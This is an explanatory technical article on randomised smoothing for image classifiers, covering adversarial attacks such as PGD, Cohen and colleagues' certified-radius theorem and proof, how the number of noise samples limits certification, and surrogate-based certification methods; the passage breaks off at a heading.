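# Randomised smoothing with few noise samples, and how averaged-gradient attacks defeat it

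## Adversarial perturbations and noise added at inference

Randomised smoothing is a defence for machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, against inputs altered to fool them. The defender adds random noise to the input, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this with fresh noise, and returns the most common label. With tens of thousands of noisy copies, the defender can prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the answer. With only a handful, or just one, the method takes little more computation than ordinary classification, but the defender can no longer prove anything practically useful. Any remaining protection depends on who the attacker is and how well they use what they know.

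### What the attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that turns a correctly classified input x into a misclassified input x + δ, although a person would give both the same label. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) describes the standard worry that a self-driving car could fail to recognise a stop sign marked with dots too faint for a driver to notice.

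Nobody has a formula for what people notice, so researchers instead limit the size of δ to a perturbation budget, written ε. An image is a list of d numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget caps the largest change to any single number, max |δⱼ| ≤ ε. An ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δⱼ²) ≤ ε, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255 (the full range from black to white), ten pixels by 80 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

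The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are not interchangeable. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, each image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift every value by 8/255, which produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm is known. Gaussian smoothing, the main kind discussed here, has guarantees in ℓ2.

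### Projected gradient descent

With the budget fixed, the attacker's optimisation problem is to find the point within distance ε of x that maximises a loss L(x, y). The loss measures how badly the classifier does, and is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. Back-propagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute ∇ₓL, the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

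A small perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly δ · ∇ₓL. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel's change to ε, this approximation is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so thousands of changes, each too small to see, can add up to a wrong label.

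The approximation gets worse the further one moves, and projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with that by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ], starting from x₀ = x

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the point to the allowed region if a step leaves it. For ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. For ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and if the accumulated change δ is longer than ε, multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the ℓ2 form against smoothed classifiers. Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss, by running gradient descent on the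 negative of the loss.

### Two attackers

PGD needs the gradient, and whether an attacker can compute it depends on their access to the model. The stronger attacker, called a white-box attacker, has the network's weights and knows any preprocessing and how the defender adds noise, including the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies. This attacker doesn't know the particular noise that the defender will draw for the altered image, but can compensate by drawing noise from the same distribution and averaging gradients over it, which is the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT).

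The weaker attacker sees only the label the classifier returns for each image, such as "cat" or "dog". Without access to the weights, they can't compute gradients directly, so they have to submit many images to estimate where the label changes. A defence can greatly hinder this attacker but barely slow one who has the weights, so a claim that added noise "stops attacks" is incomplete unless it specifies the type of attacker.

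### Three classifiers that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of smoothing often speak of "the model" when three different functions are in play.

The base classifier f is the ordinary network. It takes one image, noisy or not, and returns one label.

The smoothed classifier g is an ideal built from f. In the definition that Cohen and colleagues use,

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

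The notation N(0, σ²I) means independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate. Although its definition involves noise, g is deterministic, because the probabilities are fixed for a given input and so is the most probable label. But these probabilities can't be computed exactly when f is a neural network, so nobody runs g itself.

A defender runs the n-vote classifier, which draws n noise samples η₁, …, ηₙ and returns the most common label among f(x + η₁), …, f(x + ηₙ). Because the noise is random, the same image sent twice can get two different labels.

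The three classifiers can return different labels for the same photograph. Suppose f labels a clean photograph "fox", but labels 60% of its noisy copies "cat" and the other 40% "dog". Then f returns "fox" for the clean photograph and g always returns "cat", while the one-vote classifier returns "dog" 40% of the time and the five-vote classifier does so about 32% of the time. A theorem about g therefore does not directly apply to the label a one-vote system returns, and testing f on clean images may reveal little about g.

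In high dimensions, an image with Gaussian noise added almost never lies near the original. For a 224 × 224 colour picture and σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of about σ√d ≈ 97, while attack budgets are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that smoothing may work because these large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one.

### The defence as a procedure

1. Choose the noise level σ.
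2. Optionally, train f on noisy images, ideally with the same σ.
3. When an input x arrives, draw n independent noises from N(0, σ²I).
4. Add each noise to its own copy of x and classify every copy with f.
5. Return the majority label. With n = 1 there is only one label to return.

Cohen and colleagues add a statistical test to the last step, so their classifier returns no prediction when the vote is too close. A bare few-sample system lacks this test and always returns a prediction.

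A larger σ increases robustness but lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unattacked images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. For the images still classified correctly, larger noise allowed robustness guarantees at larger distances.

The choice of n depends mostly on money and time. Each vote requires a forward pass, one full run of the network from input to output, so ten votes take roughly ten times the computation of one. On their hardware, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an ImageNet picture with 100 noisy copies and 15 seconds with 10,000. Certifying a single picture, with 100,000 copies, took 110 seconds. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 raised accuracy on ordinary images only from 65% to 69%, so a company that labels millions of pictures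 a day has an obvious reason to use fewer copies.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, found that accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images levelled off at about ten draws. That figure is only a rough guide for the n-vote classifier, because their system, though similar, injects noise before every convolution layer (the layers that scan an image for local patterns), not only at the input, and sums the network's probabilities instead of counting labels.

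In the same experiments, 50 draws beat a single draw by about 8 percentage points under weaker attacks but, more surprisingly, did worse than a single draw under the strongest attacks. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a strong attack makes most of the noisy models wrong, so the majority is almost always wrong, while a single draw still has some chance of being right. The photograph example above is consistent with this. If only the 40% label is correct, one vote is right 40% of the time and five votes are right only 32% of the time. Taking more votes brings the answer closer to that of g, which doesn't help on inputs where the attack has already made g wrong.

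### Why the base classifier should train on noise

Step 2 is optional because voting works with any f, but leaving it out can ruin the classifier. Training only on clean images doesn't teach a network to label images with heavy Gaussian noise. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time to a conventionally trained network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attacker present fell from 92% to about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

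There is also a short mathematical reason for the training step, which both Liu and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues give in some form. Write F(x + η) for the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of a noisy copy. Jensen's inequality, applied to the convex function −log, says that

E[ −log F(x + η) ] ≥ −log E[ F(x + η) ]

where E averages over the noise. The left side is what ordinary training minimises when each training image gets fresh noise. The right side is the loss of the noise-averaged network, a smooth stand-in for g. Driving down the left side therefore pushes down a ceiling on the right. Matching the noise matters too: Cohen and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall when the training noise differed from the noise at inference, and too little training noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

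Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, compared smoothed models trained with and without noise on four image datasets, using 10,000 noisy copies per prediction. Accuracy collapsed at a lower σ in the models trained without noise. They also tested noise-trained networks without voting, and at small noise levels these resisted attack about as well as the smoothed ones. The comparison is not quite even, since the unsmoothed networks were attacked with ordinary PGD and the smoothed ones with a version of PGD built for smoothing. Still, it suggests that some of the robustness credited to noise at inference comes from noise in training. Anyone testing a one-vote defence should run the same network without inference noise as a control.

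### From heuristic to theorem

The idea began as a heuristic. Cao and Gong took a handwritten 0, used a strong attack to turn it into nine adversarial images that a network read as 1 to 9, and sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each. For most of the nine images, the network classified the majority of the sampled points as 0. The adversarial images evidently lay just across a boundary, surrounded by the correct region. Cao and Gong therefore proposed classifying each image by majority vote over points sampled uniformly from the cube around it, without retraining the network. To preserve accuracy, they chose the widest cube for which the vote was at least as accurate as the plain network on held-out images. According to Gao and colleagues, the method works without noise training only while the noise is that small.

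The defence appeared to work very well against targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. The strongest attacks of the day, by Carlini and Wagner, succeeded every time against the plain network, but less than 20% of the time against the majority vote on handwritten digits and 7% of the time on CIFAR-10. However, the attacker in these tests knew everything about the defence and used almost none of that knowledge. Because a majority vote has no useful gradient, Cao and Gong had the attacker fool the plain network and then try the resulting image on the vote. Their adapted attack pushed the image further in the same direction, and with the perturbation doubled, success on digits reached 64%. No attack they describe took a gradient through the noise.

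Liu and colleagues adjusted the Carlini–Wagner objective to account for the randomness. The attack balances fooling the network against keeping δ small, and a larger constant c puts more weight on fooling it. At c = 0.03, their defence kept 86% accuracy, compared with 9% for the undefended network. At c = 0.2, the figures were 35% and 2%. These results cover only one attack and don't establish how the defence would perform against others.

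According to Cohen and colleagues, Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantees for smoothing in a February 2018 preprint, using inequalities from differential privacy (the theory of publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data). They also trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a stronger ℓ2 guarantee. Both guarantees were loose, in that g is always more robust than they could show. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise. They derived a certified radius, a distance within which g's label provably cannot change, and showed that nobody can certify a larger one knowing only how often f returns its top two labels. Their theorem assumes nothing about f, including whether it was trained on noise, but it does need a bound on those frequencies, and the only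 way to get one is to draw noise samples and count the labels f returns.

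## The certificate and the number of noise samples it needs

Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives the same label to most copies of an image with random noise added, then most noisy copies must still get that label after an attacker shifts the image slightly. The shift moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. The certified radius is the distance at which the overlap becomes too small to guarantee a majority.

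### The theorem

Take an input x. Let c_A be the label that f gives most often to its noisy copies, p_A the probability of that label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g(x + δ) = c_A for every change δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) ≈ 3. For given probabilities, the radius is proportional to the noise level.

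With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shortens to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The short form is also valid with more classes, since the runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p_A, but it may understate the radius. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the short one gives 0.25σ.

The earlier photograph, whose noisy copies f labels "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40% of the time, has a radius of about 0.25σ. At σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.06, enough to change one colour value by 16 levels out of 255. The certificate guarantees that g will still return "cat" after any change within this distance, but not that the photograph shows a cat.

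The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula. A given radius may be less useful for a larger image, because an ℓ2 change of length 1 is less noticeable when spread over more pixels. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise, so the defender can use a larger σ and get a larger radius. For example, a 224 × 224 picture is still recognisable at a noise level that ruins a 56 × 56 version of it.

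### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, f returns A for a share p_A > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x, and the attacker moves x to x + δ. The smoothed classifier g still returns A if f returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. Since p_A is the only known fact about f, the proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier with the same p_A at x that returns A least often for noisy copies of x + δ.

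Let S be the set of points where f returns A. S has to contain a share p_A of the noise cloud around x, and the worst S contains as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. What matters for each point z is the ratio of the two Gaussian densities there:

(density around x + δ) / (density around x) = exp( (δ · (z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² )

This ratio depends on z only through δ · (z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Points on the far side of x from the attack have a low ratio, so including them in S adds a lot of probability before the move and little after it. The worst S takes the points with the lowest ratios until it has collected a share p_A. It is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

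S = { z : δ · (z − x) ≤ t }

Any other set with the same share before the move has points with a higher ratio in place of some of these, so its share after the move is at least as large. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding between two hypotheses.

It remains to find the boundary t and the share that A keeps. Around x, the quantity δ · (z − x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, so S has the required share p_A when t = σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A). Around x + δ, the quantity has the same standard deviation but mean ‖δ‖². The share of A after the move is then

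Φ( (t − ‖δ‖²) / (σ‖δ‖) ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the short formula.

For example, p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 give a radius of 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 can reduce the share of A from 90% to 61% at worst, so g keeps its label. For more than two classes, the proof adds a second flat boundary on the other side for the runner-up, whose share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). R is the distance at which the two shares meet.

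### Why the bound is tight, and what that leaves open

The base classifier f could be the worst-case classifier in the proof, which has the stated probabilities. In that case, an attack slightly longer than R changes the label of g, so p_A and p_B alone are not enough to certify a larger radius.

For a particular f, however, the true radius may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues show this with a classifier on the number line that returns B between −t and t and A everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.6, at most 45% of the noisy copies of any x fall in that interval, so g returns A everywhere and no attack can change its output. Yet at x = 0, p_A is only 0.55 and the certified radius is 0.12. A small certificate is thus weak evidence that g is fragile. If f is a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

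### PREDICT: a label or an abstention

Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that work from a sample of votes and don't need the exact value of p_A. One of them, PREDICT, is meant only to find the label of g.

1. Choose the number of votes n and a failure rate α, typically 0.001.
2. Classify n noisy copies with f. Let n_A be the count for the most common label and n_B the count for the second.
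3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly, in either direction.
4. If this probability is at most α, return the most common label. Otherwise abstain.

PREDICT returns a label different from g's with probability at most α. If 100 votes are split between two labels, one label needs at least 67 of them for PREDICT to return it at α = 0.001.

The coin test also requires a minimum number of votes. When all n votes agree, the probability in step 3 is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, with the factor of 2 because the test is two-sided. That is 0.00195 for ten votes and 0.00098 for eleven. At α = 0.001, PREDICT therefore abstains on every input with ten votes or fewer, and with eleven it answers only when they all agree.

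With more votes, abstention is fairly rare on ordinary images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 votes replaced abstentions with correct answers on 4% of images and with wrong answers on 7%, so the 100-vote version abstained mostly on images that g gets wrong.

An attacker can make abstention much more common. Inside the certified radius, g keeps its label, but the attacker may still push the votes close to an even split, where PREDICT usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading label keeps a margin. The calculation in the proof shows that, in the two-class case, the share of A stays above q as long as ‖δ‖ < σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). Requiring a 75% share, at which PREDICT with 100 votes answers about 97% of the time, reduces the radius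 by 0.67σ.

### CERTIFY: a label and a radius

CERTIFY needs more votes, because it has to show that p_A is high as well as find the leading label.

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and note the most common label.
2. Set those votes aside. Classify n fresh noisy copies, 100,000 in the experiments, and count the k copies that get the noted label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound p_low. This is the probability p at which a label would receive k or more votes out of n with a chance of exactly α.
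4. If p_low is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

If the label's true probability were below p_low, a count of k or more would have probability less than α. So with probability at least 1 − α, any radius CERTIFY returns is valid for g.

Step 1 uses separate votes because choosing the label from the same votes used to certify it would make a false certificate more likely. Suppose each vote from f is equally likely to go to either of two labels, so that no positive radius is justified, and CERTIFY uses only ten votes. If the label is fixed in advance, all ten votes go to it with probability 1/1,024, just under 0.001. If CERTIFY instead picked the label from the same ten votes, unanimity for either label would produce a false certificate, doubling the probability to about 0.002.

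The failure rate α applies to each run of CERTIFY separately. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 can produce up to ten false radii on average, and rerunning CERTIFY until the radius looks good enough invalidates the guarantee.

The safety margin in step 3 shrinks as n grows. If 99 of 100 votes agree, p_low is 0.911 and the radius is 1.35σ. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 2.29σ. Knowing that p_A is exactly 0.99 would give 2.33σ, so estimating it from samples reduces the radius by less than 2% with 100,000 votes and by over 40% with 100.

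### The ceiling set by the number of votes

The best possible outcome for the defender is that all n votes agree. The lower bound then solves pⁿ = α, so p_low = α^(1/n), and the radius cannot exceed

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

This ceiling applies even when f returns the same label everywhere and the true radius is infinite. At α = 0.001 it takes the following values:

| Votes, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certifiable radius | The same at σ = 0.25 |
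|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | none | none |
| 5 | 0.251 | none | none |
| 9 | 0.464 | none | none |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.0007 |
| 25 | 0.759 | 0.70σ | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

At α = 0.001, one vote gives a lower bound of only 0.001, because a label with that probability would still turn up in one draw out of a thousand. A certificate needs a bound above 1/2, which requires n > log₂(1/α), or at least ten votes at α = 0.001 and five at α = 0.05. Raising α reduces the number of votes needed but allows more of the certificates to be false.

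Beyond the minimum, each further step in radius needs far more votes than the last. Certifying a radius of 1σ takes 40 unanimous votes, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114 and 4σ takes about 218,000 (Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ). This is because the gap between p_low and 1 shrinks only as 6.9/n, whereas the Gaussian tail beyond R shrinks roughly as exp(−R²/2σ²). The ceiling on the certified radius therefore grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. This ceiling also explains why graphs of certified accuracy against radius fall suddenly to zero instead of fading out.

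If the votes are the only evidence, no statistical procedure can validly claim a lower bound on p_A above α^(1/n) after n unanimous votes. Suppose one did. A classifier whose true p_A lay between α^(1/n) and the claimed bound would produce n unanimous votes with probability p_Aⁿ, which is more than α, and the claim would be false each time. The procedure would therefore exceed its allowed failure rate of α. Certifying a large radius from a few votes requires other information, such as other images or the internal structure of f.

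### Accepting a smaller radius

The simplest way to save computation is to run fewer noisy copies and accept the radius they support. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how much this reduces the radius. They used Cohen and colleagues' published classifiers, kept α at 0.001, and averaged the certified radius over test images, counting abstentions as zero.

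On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.385 with 10,000 votes, 0.319 with 1,000, 0.203 with 100 and 0.090 with 25. Across all the noise levels tested, cutting the votes from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 18% to 30% on ImageNet. Cutting them to 100 reduced it by about half on both datasets. The abstract gives a typical loss of about 20% when the number of votes is reduced by "one or two orders of magnitude", but the measurements support that figure only for a tenfold reduction.

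Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb. If p_A is at least 0.8 for nearly all images, the average radius from n votes is about (1 − 1.64 · z/√n) times what unlimited votes would give, where z = 3.09 for α = 0.001. The rule approximates the binomial distribution with a Gaussian, which is reasonable for hundreds of votes but poor for a few dozen. At 25 votes it gives no radius, although in the experiments a fifth to a quarter of the 10,000-vote radius remained. A defender can use the rule to estimate whether more votes are likely to reach a target radius, and stop early if they aren't.

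The formal guarantee still holds here because the radius comes from a Clopper–Pearson bound on real votes and doesn't depend on the rule of thumb. The one flaw in the algorithm as written is that it uses the same votes to choose the label and to compute the bound, which CERTIFY avoids. This hardly matters for images where one label has a clear lead, and using a few separate votes to choose the label would fix it.

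### A different number of votes for each image

A defender who needs a particular radius, say 0.5, can use fewer votes on easy images. Seferis and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2022) that certifies with a small sample, such as 1,000 votes, and draws more only if the resulting radius is too small.

The guarantee depends on how the defender decides when to stop sampling. It still holds if a pilot sample fixes n and the bound then uses n fresh votes. If the defender instead keeps checking the running count and stops when the radius is large enough, each check adds another chance of stopping on a lucky streak, which an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for. Dividing α by the number of planned checks corrects for this. With ten checks, the correction lowers the ceiling on the radius at 1,000 votes only slightly, from 2.46σ to 2.36σ. Confidence sequences, which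 are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, allow continuous checking.

The savings so far are modest. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) ran two methods of this general kind on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10,000 votes. The method with a pilot sample used an average of 5,883 votes per image, and the one with early stopping used 7,281. The early-stopping method computed its final radius from an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, so its guarantee is in doubt unless the final votes were fresh.

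### Using the runner-up's votes

CERTIFY uses the short formula, which ignores how the remaining votes are divided. If p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51σ, while the short one certifies no radius because p_A is below 1/2. But the full formula needs an upper limit on every rival label as well as a lower limit on the leader. The Bonferroni correction, the standard way to make many limits hold at once, divides α by the number of classes. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, α = 0.001 becomes one in a million per class, which makes every limit looser.

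Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the number of limits. They use 100 initial votes to sort the labels into the leader, the runner-up and a merged group of all the rest. If the merged group has more votes than the runner-up, they split labels off from it. This usually gives three to five groups. They then draw 10,000 more votes and divide α by the number of groups. The guarantee still holds because an upper limit on a merged group also covers every label in it, and the grouping is fixed before the second round of votes. Delattre and colleagues also argue that Voráček and Hein (2023) and Voráček (2024) divided α incorrectly when they used the full formula, and they give a counterexample.

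Their method helps on images where f is unsure and many rival classes share the remaining votes, but it does not help a defender with few votes. When all the votes agree, there is no runner-up, and dividing α by three slightly lowers the largest radius that 100 votes can certify, from 1.50σ to 1.43σ.

The same paper also proposes a radius that could in principle exceed the ceiling because it uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its outputs can change as the input moves. It is hard to find a value for this constant that is both provable and small enough to be useful. For a 110-layer network trained with noise at σ = 0.5, multiplying the limits for each layer gives a provable value of about 10 billion, which is far too large. A search for the steepest nearby change gives 19, but it may have missed a steeper one. Delattre and colleagues therefore present the resulting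 radius as an approximation, not a certificate, and use it to help explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their certificates guarantee.

### Replacing the votes with a second network

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) uses votes from other images to certify a new one. It collects 100,000 votes for each CIFAR-10 training image and trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. To certify a new image, it first runs PREDICT with 100 real votes to find the label. If the surrogate's top label matches, it multiplies the surrogate's predicted share for that label by 100,000 and puts the result into the Clopper–Pearson formula as though it were a count. This takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for 100,000 real votes, but collecting the training data took 180 to 190 hours.

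The comparison with honest 100-vote certification shows what they hoped to gain:

| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Certified at radius 0.25 | Certified at radius 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 votes | 63.2% | 43.1% | 0.435 |
| 100 votes | 50.8% | 0% | 0.206 |
| Surrogate (20-layer network) | 58.5% | 42.3% | 0.390 |

The zero in the 100-vote row is due to the ceiling. At σ = 0.25, a hundred votes can't certify a radius above 0.38, however robust the classifier is. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is just above 0.75, and the 100-vote version certified 15.3% of images at radius 0.75. If α was the usual 0.001, all 100 votes must have agreed on each of those images, since a single dissenting vote would have reduced the radius to 0.67.

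The surrogate can exceed the ceiling, but its radius is no longer guaranteed. The Clopper–Pearson formula accounts for chance variation in a count of independent votes. A predicted share has no such variation, but the network may predict it badly, and the formula doesn't account for that error. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates lack a mathematical foundation. In their error analysis, the surrogate's radius exceeded the radius from real votes on 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%.

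They point out that the surrogate's radius can exceed the sampled radius without being false, because the sampled radius is conservative. With 100,000 votes, however, the safety margin is only 1% to 2% at the radii where these overestimates typically occurred. Many of the overestimates must therefore exceed what the theorem would allow even if p_A were known exactly.

Park and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June 2026, try to put a guarantee back. Their method, RRISE, also trains a surrogate on recorded votes, 10,000 per image, and then measures how far the surrogate tends to overestimate:

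1. Set aside a group of calibration images that played no part in training the surrogate.
2. For each one, take the surrogate's top probability and subtract a Clopper–Pearson lower bound computed from real votes for the same label.
3. Sort these differences and choose a correction large enough to cover most of them, for instance 75%.
4. For a new image, subtract the correction from the surrogate's top probability. If the result is still above 1/2, put it into σΦ⁻¹(·) to get the radius.

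This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put limits on future ones. Certifying a new image takes a single forward pass and no noise. On CIFAR-10, RRISE labelled 70.3% of images correctly with a positive radius, compared with 70.9% for 10,000 real votes, and the gap was under one percentage point on all four datasets. Including preparation, RRISE needed less total computation than drawing 10,000 votes per image after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

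Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for RRISE, but it is weaker than that of CERTIFY. CERTIFY fails with probability at most α on any image, while RRISE limits the failure rate only on average over images, so it could return the same wrong radius for a particular image on every run. The failures could also occur mainly on the images that receive certificates.

The main experiments also allow a failure rate of 25% for every method, including ordinary voting. At that rate, ordinary voting needs few samples too. Ten unanimous votes certify 1.13σ, compared with 0.003σ at a failure rate of 0.1%, and a hundred certify 2.20σ. A comparison with 10,000 votes therefore overstates how much sampling the surrogate saves. Park and colleagues also tested stricter rates, down to 1%. To reach 0.1%, RRISE would need at least about 1,000 calibration images, and the correction would have to cover nearly the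 worst overestimate among them.

A more serious problem for a defence is the assumption that the new images and the calibration images could all have come from the same source in any order. Park and colleagues list changes in the input distribution as a limitation. An attacker who alters an image breaks the assumption on purpose, and can look for alterations that make the surrogate overconfident. Another problem is that the radius applies to g, but the user receives the surrogate's label. If RRISE certifies a clean image, g gives the same label to every altered version within the radius, but the surrogate, an ordinary network that takes one image without noise, may not.

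## What a single noise sample guarantees

One vote can't certify any radius at a useful confidence level, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The proof of the certified radius bounds how far an attack can reduce the share of noisy copies that f labels correctly. For the one-vote classifier, that share is the chance of a correct answer. The same bound therefore limits how often an attack can cause a wrong answer, though users can't use it to check whether a particular answer is right.

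### A bound on the error rate

The one-vote classifier returns f(x + η) for a single noise draw η, so its output is random. If the label that f gives most often under noise is correct, a single vote is correct with probability p_A.

Now suppose the attacker chooses δ first and the defender draws the noise afterwards. The worst-case classifier from the proof gives the lowest share of noisy copies that f can still label correctly after the attack, so

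P( f(x + δ + η) = c_A ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The right-hand side is the minimum probability that one vote returns the leading label, whereas g only needs it to be above 1/2. This probability equals 50% at the certified radius and keeps falling beyond it. The bound also holds when the correct label isn't the leading one, with the correct label's probability in place of p_A. If f labels 30% of an image's noisy copies correctly and another label leads, g is always wrong, but at σ = 0.25 one vote is still right at least 18% of the time after an attack of length 0.1.

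The bound holds only if the attacker does not know the noise η in advance. An attacker who did would be attacking f at the fixed point x + η, where f has the usual weaknesses of an ordinary network.

The guarantee is also hard to use for a single image, because it depends on p_A. If p_A is set to 0.001, the lower bound from one draw, the guaranteed chance of a correct answer under an attack of length 2σ is less than one in a million. A defender can measure p_A with thousands of votes, but then the method no longer saves computation.

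### More votes favour whichever label leads

For an image with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, g has a certified radius of 0.58. The table gives the lowest possible chance of a correct majority after attacks of various lengths, assuming two classes.

| Attack length | One vote | Five votes | A hundred votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 73% | over 99% |
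| 0.75 | 25% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An attack of length 0.5 is inside the certified radius, so g is certain to keep its label, but a single vote may still be wrong 37% of the time. If a company certifies g offline with 100,000 votes and then answers customers with one vote, the guarantee it advertises doesn't apply to those answers.

Beyond the radius, extra votes can reduce accuracy. If an attack lowers the true class's probability to 40%, as in the earlier photograph example, and raises one wrong class to 60%, a single vote is right 40% of the time, but a hundred votes give the true class a majority less than 2% of the time. With two classes, an odd number of votes is more accurate than a single vote only if the true class has more than half the probability.

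One vote can therefore look more robust than a hundred on images where g has failed. Across a test set, this advantage can cancel out the disadvantage of using one vote on images that g still classifies correctly. If an attack leaves the true class at 63% on half the images and at 40% on the other half, one vote and a hundred votes both score about 51%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the hundred-vote classifier gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, while the one-vote classifier makes mistakes throughout.

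A majority vote can even be less accurate than every classifier in it. For example, three fixed noise draws give three classifiers. Suppose that, under attack, the first mislabels images A and B, the second B and C, and the third A and C. Each classifier gets one image in three right, and so does picking one at random, on average, but the majority vote gets none right because two of the three classifiers are wrong on every image. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random choice among classifiers never has a higher error rate under attack than its worst member. It also constructs two linear classifiers whose averaged output does worse than either of them.

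### Submitting the same image again

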